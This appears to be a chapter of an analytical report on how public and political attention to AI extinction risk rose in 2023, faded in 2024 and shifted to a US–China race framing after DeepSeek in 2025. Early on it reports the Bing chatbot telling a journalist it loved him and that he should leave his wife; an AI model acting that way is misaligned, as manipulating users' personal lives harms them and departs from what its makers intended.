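OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. The public could now try a major advance in AI for themselves. For the first few months, people mostly talked about what the program could do for them, such as write a school essay. Alarm about AI came months after the release, and searches about existential risk rose only in the spring of 2023.

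### From Bing to the pause letter

In February 2023 Microsoft gave some users of its search engine, Bing, access to a chatbot. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose of the New York Times, the chatbot produced messages saying that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. According to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Microsoft's chief technology officer called Roose's article one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history. That claim is second-hand, since he didn't work for the newspaper. Roose's article wasn't about extinction, but it gave readers a memorable example of an AI system doing something its makers hadn't intended, which readers in 2014 had needed to imagine.

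OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March. The Future of Life Institute's next open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, though the press picked it up a week later. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to force them to stop if they wouldn't do so themselves. The letter warned of propaganda, job losses, and nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but it doesn't use the word "extinction".

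More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) covered the letter. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and the founder of the Canadian institute Mila, signed too (Mila, 2023). The total eventually passed 31,000, about four times as many as signed the January 2015 letter. Anyone could add a name online, so the total is weak evidence of expert opinion. None of the leading labs paused. The organisers clarified in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they weren't asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already in use.

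Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought the letter asked for far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in Time magazine on 29 March, he predicted that if anyone built superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent them. He admitted that this was a huge request, but thought that people hearing about the danger for the first time deserved to know what he believed it would take.

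Both warnings reached the White House the next day, but the people in the briefing room weren't treating them as urgent. According to The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), a reporter asked whether the administration would regulate AI as the signatories wanted. He then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction and asked whether she agreed that it "does not sound good". People in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre said several times that the government had a "comprehensive process in place".

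### Hinton, the Senate and a one-sentence statement

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton, then 75, had done much of the research on neural networks that led to ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduces a tweet in which he said he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering how his words affected Google, and not to criticise the company. Brown, writing for MIT's business school, reports that he also gave his age as a reason.

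Royle (2023), in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*, reports that Hinton estimated he had received a request to talk every two minutes since his announcement. Musk, Senator Bernie Sanders and the White House were among those who asked for his advice. Hinton told the Guardian, "I'm not a policy guy," and said he could see no simple solution like the one for climate change, which was to stop burning carbon.

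On 4 May, five weeks after the laughter in the briefing room, the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to the White House to discuss how to make their products safe before release.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, alongside an IBM executive and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI. Altman said government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks" of increasingly powerful systems (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*). The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that the senators understood the danger differently. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording of his own cloned voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. He said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of millions of jobs.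 Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

Later in the Senate hearing, Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 warning about extinction from superhuman machine intelligence. He suggested that Altman may have had the effect on jobs in mind, and within a minute the discussion had turned to employment, with Altman answering him about jobs.

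On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories, as well as Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had signed.

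*Statement on AI Extinction* says the organisers hoped to bring extinction further into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. Their preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the worst risks. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global* quotes Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, as saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". In 2016, Karnofsky had thought publicity might do more harm than good.

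News organisations in the United States, Germany and Australia covered the one-sentence statement within about a day, and Time's cover that June read "The End of Humanity". The press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed AI threatened humanity's future. The statement can't have caused that result, because the poll came first.

### Bletchley and the OpenAI boardroom

The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Days earlier, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in a speech, but said people needn't lose sleep over the risk yet. President Biden, who had reportedly grown more worried about AI after watching a "Mission: Impossible" film, signed an order on AI two days before the summit opened. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and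 China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The Bletchley summit is strong evidence that governments were paying attention, but weaker evidence of public attention because it was closed to the public. When Sunak interviewed Musk afterwards, many headlines were about Musk's prediction that people would eventually not need to work. Searches for existential risk had fallen back months earlier. Similarly, in some of the policy areas Peters and Hogwood studied, officials were busiest after the public had begun to lose interest, although the gap there was a decade rather than months.

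On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days he had a deal to return. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had signed the May statement, voted to remove Altman and then joined the employees in demanding his return.

Many people assumed the board had removed Altman out of fear of what OpenAI was building, and a press report about a secret research breakthrough reinforced that assumption. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not done so over any specific disagreement about safety. The crisis got enormous coverage, but nobody involved issued a public warning about extinction. Much of the interest was in whether Altman would get his job back, so not all of it was attention to AI risk.

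### Why these warnings carried further than those of 2014

In 2023 people could use ChatGPT to judge for themselves how powerful AI was becoming, instead of relying on Hawking's or Musk's word as they had in 2014. Hawley told the Senate hearing that it couldn't have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". But millions of people used ChatGPT for three months without much public talk of extinction, so access alone didn't prompt that discussion. Bing's strange messages and the arrival of GPT-4, less than four months after ChatGPT, probably made people more willing to listen to warnings. GPT-4 and the pause letter came barely two weeks apart, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

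The people giving the warnings had also changed. Hawking was a physicist and Musk a businessman, so AI researchers could dismiss both as outsiders. Hinton and Bengio had helped invent the methods behind the new systems, and Altman's company was selling one. Hinton had changed his mind late in his career and now said he partly regretted his life's work. But expertise alone had not been enough to start a wave in 2019, when Russell published *Human Compatible*. And Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, still thought the fear was misplaced.

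Governments also responded to this wave. In 2016 the White House had concluded that superintelligence should have little influence on policy. In 2023 a hearing, a meeting of company heads and a summit gave reporters new events to cover, much as the public arenas model predicts. These events all came after interest in extinction had begun to rise, so they could have prolonged the wave but not started it.

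Editors also had a commercial reason to keep publishing warnings. Steve Rose of the Guardian wrote in mid-2023, in a tweet he later deleted, that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best cases. Ian Hogarth, an investor, said that his essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. Two months later the British government put him in charge of its AI taskforce. Freethink, which collected these examples, cites them as proof that bad news attracts more readers. The Guardian example is the strongest because it compares two articles. But the headline on the worst-case article quoted Yudkowsky saying that everyone "could fall over dead in the same second", and a duller headline might have narrowed the gap.

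### Who wrote the warnings in Sweden

The famous letters give the impression that company heads and celebrities led the debate. *Setting the AI Agenda* tested who led it in Sweden by also recording who wrote its 74 opinion articles, which run to October 2023:

| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No argument about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Companies | 1 | 6 | 9 |
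| Companies and academics together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Campaign groups and charities | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |

Academics wrote or co-wrote ten of the eleven articles about long-term risk, including extinction, and politicians wrote none. The researchers concluded that an academic elite was leading the debate. This was unusual for Sweden, where voters had tended to follow their parties on technical questions such as computers and robotics. The study's published totals differ from these figures by one or two for every group except academics, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

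The academics who warned about extinction were a small and particular group. No computer scientist wrote an article about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote all four articles from his discipline, which suggests that a single professor can account for much of what looks like a national debate.

The debate in Sweden also started before the pause letter. On 18 February 2023, the newspaper Göteborgs-Posten published an article that accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it published a second, whose title said that scaremongering about AI was hiding the real problems. One of the study's researchers had co-written the second article, so a colleague classified it.

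The study counts who wrote articles, which isn't quite the same as who set the agenda. Editors decide what to print, and readers may have cared more about Hinton's interviews than about any Swedish professor's articles.

### Did the companies gain from the alarm?

The Los Angeles Times reported the May statement the same day in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), and also asked in the headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The suspicion is understandable, because a company that says its product might one day end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

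Other critics thought the companies wanted to shape regulation. Nature's editors wrote in June that talk of AI destroying humanity "plays into the tech companies' agenda", partly because it hindered regulation of the harm AI was already doing. In October, Andrew Ng told an Australian newspaper that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. A licensing requirement could put small rivals out of business while costing large companies very little.

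Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which didn't fit Ng's theory. His reply is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the fear, but it doesn't show that they made no use of it. The fear is also much older than any of their products. Altman's answer, in effect, was that he was asking for rules that would bind his own company. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reports that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI. That would have spared small developers, at least at first.

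The company heads' actions are more informative than their stated motives. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the statement in May, which committed them to nothing, but not the March letter, which asked them to stop training larger models. Time reported in June that OpenAI had lobbied for lighter rules in the European Union while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. This looks like ordinary self-interest, but not like the behavior of a company that wanted strict rules in order to crush its rivals. Musk signed the March letter two weeks after registering his own AI company. None of this proves that any of them were insincere. Altman had described the danger in early 2015, before OpenAI existed.

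Freethink instead blames the wealthy donors who fund work on existential risk, many of them connected to effective altruism. It points out that the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, which journalists rarely mentioned when they quoted its warnings. Readers could reasonably want to know about the donation, but the institute had the money for over a year before the wave began. The money may help explain why campaigners were ready with a letter when GPT-4 appeared, but it doesn't explain why so many people suddenly wanted to read it.

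## How the surge faded during 2024

Most of the public's curiosity about extinction had faded before 2024 began. Searches for existential risk fell back within months of their rise in the spring of 2023. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in searches for "AI extinction", which peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and barely changed around the Bletchley summit that November. The decline in 2024 was mostly among politicians, company heads and journalists, who had kept talking about extinction after most people stopped searching for it.

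### What faded and what did not

State of AI (2024), an investor's annual review of the field, reported in October that discussion of existential risk had "cooled off", especially after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI. The same investor noted in Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts* that the review's section on safety research was its longest ever, even though the debate "seemed much cooler".

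AI stayed in the news, but extinction was a small part of the coverage of its dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news coverage by type of risk and found existential risks in 6.7% of its North American sample and 9.0% of its European one. Risks to society appeared in 50.9% of the North American sample. A single set of figures can't show a decline, but these suggest that someone could follow AI news closely and seldom read about extinction.

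People's stated concern about AI hardly changed. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in polls from 2023 and 2025 were concerned about losing control of AI, though they also cite a 2024 poll that suggested less concern about AI's harms. Awareness of the idea that AI could cause human extinction showed no sign of falling either. In a series of small online surveys that asked Americans an open question, 12% connected AI with human extinction in April 2023 and 15% did in April 2024, a difference too small to count as a rise.

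### The departures from OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the company in mid-May 2024, six months after he had voted to remove Altman and then changed his mind. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) described him as the last influential leader at OpenAI known to question Altman's push to release AI quickly. A day after the article appeared, Jan Leike, who had co-led the team on controlling superhuman AI with Sutskever, posted a complaint that safety had come second to products.

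Neither Sutskever's nor Leike's departure set off a wave of public attention. Sutskever gave no warning, and said in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike did warn of problems, but much of what he wrote concerned the company's priorities, so readers could easily take it for a workplace dispute. OpenAI also had livelier news that month. It had just demonstrated a chatty voice assistant, and within days the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that one of the assistant's voices sounded like hers.

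The departures may have mattered more to people who already followed AI policy. Former researchers from OpenAI and Google helped champion a California bill that summer, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

### California's SB 1047

The bill was Senate Bill 1047, by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), their developers would have had to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to turn the models off, and the attorney general could have held them liable for harm. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) gives cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction as examples of the harms the bill was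 meant to prevent.

The bill had three co-sponsors, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported it: the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group that wanted a public computing cluster for researchers. Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed the bill. Some of the support had little to do with extinction. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill, observed that some of the actors who endorsed it dismissed the possibility of catastrophe.

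OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after Wiener amended it. Three of the biggest AI companies thus fought a bill aimed at the largest models, which is some evidence against the theory that big AI companies stir up fear to burden small rivals.

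In public, supporters talked mostly about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents replied that the bill would drive companies out of California and hurt open-source developers, and that the federal government should make such rules. Wiener compared the two camps to gangs fighting over turf, according to Fortune (2024).

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people a "false sense of security" when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a system, so strict standards would apply even to a large model's most basic functions. But he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and noted that he had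 signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

Astral Codex Ten called these reasons a pretence, since nobody on either side had asked for stricter rules on small models. It suspected that Newsom was trying to please donors such as the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall vote. The donation doesn't show why he vetoed the bill. The blog is right that his first objection was odd, but many people did share his second, that governments should regulate the uses of AI instead of the models.

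After the veto, even Wiener spoke mainly about corporate power. He called the veto a setback for people who believe in "oversight of massive corporations", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

### How much voters noticed

The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that the bill had brought AI safety to the front of a national movement. The polls don't support this claim.

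The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank worried about catastrophic risk, ran two of them. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) is from July. For the September poll, AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the institute agreed the wording with Ball. Opponents publicised Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, and a co-sponsor paid for Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). In all four polls, people read a description of the bill before giving an opinion on it:

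| Poll | Respondents | What they read first | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Californians | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | Likely voters in California | A new state agency, and fines for small start-ups | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action, September | Registered voters across the US | Safety tests to prevent catastrophic harm | 78% | 12% |
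| AIPI and Ball, September | Likely voters in California | Arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

None of the pollsters reported asking whether people had heard of the bill. But support within one state ranged from 28% to 62% depending on how the bill was described, which is what one would expect if many respondents were learning about it from the pollster. In July, 34% didn't know whether Newsom should sign it, and 47% said a representative's support for it wouldn't affect their vote. Rosenblatt found that 87% of likely voters had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but that includes topics such as chatbots and share prices, so it doesn't show how many had heard of the bill.

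Both balanced wordings produced about 60% support. Californians seem to have liked the idea when someone explained it to them, but to have given it little thought otherwise.

### Why the talk died down

Axios wrote that doomsday scenarios looked far-fetched once people had got used to the limits and frustrations of chatbots. Familiarity probably made AI less startling, but it apparently did not reassure people, because the share who told pollsters they were worried did not fall. It did not prevent later alarm either, even though far more Americans had used a chatbot by September 2026.

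The lack of a new shock fits the decline better. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, but didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. To most users, its 2024 products looked like improved versions of what they already had. AI companies also carried on despite the pause letter, and no visible disaster followed. But this explanation is hard to disprove, as it is for the quiet years after 2016.

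Searches for existential risk had fallen before the war in Gaza began in October 2023, although elections and wars did compete for space in the news. The American election had a clearer effect on Congress, which held many hearings on AI in 2023 and then, as Fortune reported, mostly gave up on acting until after the vote. That left reporters with less to cover. AI also did not disrupt the year's many elections as people had feared, according to *A Year of Contending Forces*, and that false alarm may have made people more doubtful of other warnings about AI.

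Some of the attention had moved to government and research work that the public rarely follows. The US AI Safety Institute was writing guidance on national security risks, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) lists research on stopping models from producing output that helps criminals. Such work can continue for years without much news coverage. It may have calmed people who had wanted somebody to take charge, though no evidence shows that it did.

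The campaign by companies and investors mattered a great deal in Sacramento. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, called Andreessen Horowitz's part in it a "winning crusade". But the fight put catastrophic risk in the news, and Newsom wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. Organised opposition is a good explanation for the bill's failure, but it does little to explain why the public had lost interest a year earlier.

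Companies probably influenced the news more by having things to sell. According to State of AI, existential risk had taken a back seat as companies tried to make money from AI. A 2018 study of British coverage, summarised in Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, linked nearly 60% of articles to the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. If that was still roughly true in 2024, a busier industry would have filled more of the AI coverage with its own announcements.

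In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the newest models were improving less than their makers had hoped. These reports came too late to explain the decline in attention, which Axios had noted in May and State of AI in October, and at most they delayed a revival.

Attention fell mostly because no new shock came and the novelty wore off. Downs would have expected people to lose interest as they learned what a solution would cost. SB 1047 set off a loud argument about costs, but that happened in the summer of 2024, about a year after searches had dropped.

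### Do warnings of extinction move people?

Trippenbach and colleagues offered a more general explanation in November 2025. They want the public to press for AI regulation, and they argue that warning of extinction is a bad way to achieve this. Three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass movement. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in late August 2025 with news about the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT.

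They give three psychological reasons. People who are reminded of death tend to defend their existing beliefs and push the reminder away. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage most with things they can connect to their own lives. That is harder to do with an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through, than with the loss of a child, which any parent can imagine.

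The researchers tested which warnings work by showing 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random, and the person chose the most and least persuasive reasons to act, for instance by signing a petition. A message scores zero if people pick it as most persuasive about as often as least persuasive. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk did a little better among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth.

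Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking is unlikely to be due to chance. But three messages are few to represent a theme, and one badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health. The method also compares messages only with each other, so one theme must rank last even if all six would persuade people to sign petitions. Participants in the study did not have to sign anything.

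The search data are weaker evidence, because the chart includes a huge spike for "AI suicide" that makes almost any other phrase look close to zero. The researchers concede that Google Trends is a limited guide and that they have no direct experimental evidence that their three psychological mechanisms apply to AI.

Events in September 2026 challenged this argument. Coxon's post was about death, assumed that AI would improve very fast, and described nothing that readers had experienced, yet it reached a huge audience within days. The paper had used "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as an example of a message so stark that most people would probably dismiss it, but sales of the book with that title jumped in the week of Coxon's post.

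The paper acknowledges that a bold message can catch people's attention before they dismiss it, but its main claim is about action. The events of 2026 fit that claim better. Few people based their vote on AI that November, while opponents of data centres, which people can see from the road, won nearly all of their local contests. However, the vote came only two months after the post, and signing a petition is much easier than changing one's vote.

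The paper may also overstate how much a message's wording matters compared with who delivers it. Everything on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group that warns of extinction, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A single video that the group paid an established creator to make with it got 1.6 million. Those views don't show that the video persuaded anyone, but they do show that audiences will watch a video about extinction if someone they already follow presents it.

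### The verdicts at the end of 2024

Several writers concluded around the end of 2024 that the "doomers" had lost. In Techdirt's *2024*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote that "AI panic" had peaked and then fallen. She described a pattern in which campaigners frighten people and win support for strict rules, and those who listened later regret it. Her examples were the European Union's AI Act, whose lead author had said the bar might be too high, and SB 1047. SB 1047 doesn't fit the pattern well, because Newsom vetoed it and it never took effect. She also expected Donald Trump's incoming administration to be less willing to listen to warnings of doom.

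*Apocalypse Not* (2025) found it surprising how little anyone had heard from doomers in 2024, and judged that the technologists had won the fight over SB 1047 "for now". Its author fully expected more anxiety about AI in the coming year.

These writers described 2024 accurately, but their verdicts look poor as forecasts, except for the one qualified with "for now". Politicians and journalists had moved on, and weeks later the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek prompted them to discuss a race instead, but the worry that pollsters measured in 2023 remained. Axios had made the narrower claim that people who wanted to move fast now ran the industry, which the later surge of public attention does not contradict.

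Sceptics had to make their case again in September 2026. The computer scientist Cal Newport answered the warnings from Anthropic's employees by arguing that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible. He may be right, but researchers gave Hawking and Musk much the same reply in 2014, and it didn't end the argument then either.

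## DeepSeek, the Paris summit and the turn to a race with China

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House, a little-known Chinese company called DeepSeek released an AI model named R1. It performed about as well as OpenAI's recent models, apparently cost far less to build, and was free to download and modify. Within a month, the American vice-president had told a summit in Paris that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, and Britain had removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute. The dates only weakly support the idea that DeepSeek shifted the discussion from AI's dangers to a race with China.

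### Four weeks in early 2025

Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI the same day R1 came out. On 21 January he appeared with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Two days later he signed his own order, whose stated aim was "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (quoted in Glickman, Kak and Myers West, *The Great AI Grift*, 2026).

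Most people didn't notice DeepSeek immediately. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), which examined posts about the company on that social network, dates the peak of public attention to 27 January, a week after the release. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American App Store. The chipmaker Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion in market value that day, apparently because investors feared developers would need fewer of its chips.

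Trump called DeepSeek's release "a wake-up call for our industries", according to Mintz's *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (2025). The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* notes that President Eisenhower thought the gap in space technology threatened national security, and that the United States founded NASA soon afterwards.

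The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit before the United States had launched any satellite, whereas DeepSeek roughly caught up with products that American companies were already selling. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* rejected the Sputnik comparison for now but still accepted the idea of a race, calling R1 "a new chapter in the AI race".

On 11 February Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities. He cast China as an authoritarian competitor, according to Columbia Journalism Review. He also advised suspicion when large companies ask for safety rules, a suspicion critics had voiced about OpenAI in 2023. About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain declined. Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

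### One event, several possible stories

Journalists could have covered R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares without describing a race between countries. They could have treated R1 mainly as good news for anyone who wanted cheap AI, or as a sign that investors had overpaid for American companies. Antonia Hmaidi, who studies China at a Berlin institute, took the second view in WBHM's *DeepSeek*, saying it showed how much the United States "was living in a bubble". Journalists could also have focused on the danger, because nobody can recall a capable model once people have downloaded it.

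People in Washington acted on the idea of a race with China. Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) quotes Senator Mark Warner, who doubted that DeepSeek was as powerful as claimed but still wanted to stop China from getting the most advanced American models.

CSIS thought the Chinese government had probably orchestrated R1's release, since three other Chinese laboratories announced strong models around the same time. But the announcements came just before the Lunar New Year, and companies have their own reasons to publish before a long holiday. Viola Zhou, who reports on Chinese technology, told Columbia Journalism Review that DeepSeek's researchers seemed to see R1 as a scientific breakthrough they were proud to share. She added that the company had built on Silicon Valley's research and stockpiled Nvidia chips early, so it hadn't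 made American chips unnecessary.

Bulldog Reporter counted about 70,000 press mentions of DeepSeek worldwide early in the week of the crash, over 63,000 of them on 26 January. These figures are rough and should be read with some caution, because Bulldog Reporter also reports a stock market fall for OpenAI, which had no publicly traded shares.

One team used software to label 1,039 statements in 27 English-language articles about DeepSeek as positive, negative or neutral. About 65% were neutral in both Chinese and Western outlets. The rest were mostly negative in the 13 Western articles (27% negative, 8% positive) and about evenly split in the 14 Chinese ones (17% negative, 18% positive). The negative statements in Western articles were mainly about disrupted markets, geopolitical tension and security. This fits the idea that DeepSeek alarmed Western journalists for reasons other than the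 risk of extinction, but 27 articles is a small sample, and statements from the same article aren't independent.

*Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other* (Lupano, 2025) compared 27 commentaries on the Chinese website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, with 15 articles from its Italian edition. The Chinese commentaries urged private companies to serve progress led by the Party. The Italian edition was more assertive and presented China as a "technological powerhouse", although both editions portrayed the country as cooperative. Graphika, which tracks online influence campaigns, found Chinese state-linked accounts promoting the claim that DeepSeek threatened American dominance, so the idea of a race had promoters in both China and the United States.

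### How the race frame works

The race frame presents AI as a contest that a country or company must win. In this frame, the danger is falling behind, so caution looks risky.

Suppose a country slows its AI companies down. This reduces the chance of a catastrophic accident by *a*, and increases the chance that a rival gets ahead by *b*. If an accident would cost *C* and falling behind would cost *L*, slowing down is worthwhile when

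*a × C > b × L*

People who warn of extinction argue that *C* is enormous. Someone who sees AI as a race with China can accept this and dispute the other three quantities. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay in which Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was China winning global dominance, which would make *L* enormous too. If China would build the dangerous system anyway, American caution prevents very little, so *a* is small. If the race is close, even a short delay could lose it, so *b* is large.

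R1 mattered most for *b*. An American who believed that China was years behind could think a six-month pause would barely reduce the US lead. After R1, the same pause seemed like it might eliminate that lead. This person's opinion about whether AI could kill everyone needn't have changed.

### Race talk before DeepSeek

Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race with China back to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build AI with general, human-level abilities, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition could leave the United States behind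 China. Opponents of California's bill SB 1047 said in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI Arms Race With China* (2025) described the industry's enthusiasm for the race as a shift, because many technology executives had previously favoured sharing their models openly. The emphasis may have changed, but Zuckerberg's testimony shows that the argument was hardly new to them.

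Some people who feared AI catastrophe also helped spread the idea of an AI race with China. Jason Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford before he worked on a national commission that in 2021 called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment. He later helped establish the controls that the Biden administration introduced in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction and has also argued for keeping advanced chips from China. Holding both views makes sense if AI will soon be powerful enough to endanger everyone, because it could then also give one country a decisive advantage. Transformer discloses that its main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the research centres behind these ideas.

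For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019, along with 4.9 million public tweets that used the hashtag #AI. He used keyword lists to identify tweets that mentioned international competition, ethics or innovation. The share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned competition rose from nearly zero to about a quarter, years before DeepSeek existed.

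Schiff then tested whether Congress was following the public. In weeks when public tweeting about AI was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 22% more on the subject. For tweets about competition, the difference was only 4%, which could easily be due to chance. He suggests that politicians may have been listening to military and foreign policy experts instead. But only 187 of the congressional tweets mentioned competition, so the test could easily have missed a small effect. People who use the hashtag #AI are also unlikely to be typical voters.

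Race talk didn't drive out talk of harm in those years. Ethics rose even faster in Congress's tweets, from nearly none to about half.

### Did DeepSeek cause the turn?

Much of what people remember as the response to DeepSeek happened before the public had heard of it:

| Date | Event | Could DeepSeek have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Republicans promise to repeal Biden's order | No |
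| 2024 | France names its summit the AI Action Summit | No |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | No; R1 came out the same day |
| 21 January | Stargate; a newspaper advertisement tells Trump that America "Must Win the AI War" | Very unlikely |
| 23 January | Trump's order on AI dominance | Unlikely |
| 27 January | Trump's "wake-up call" remark | Yes |
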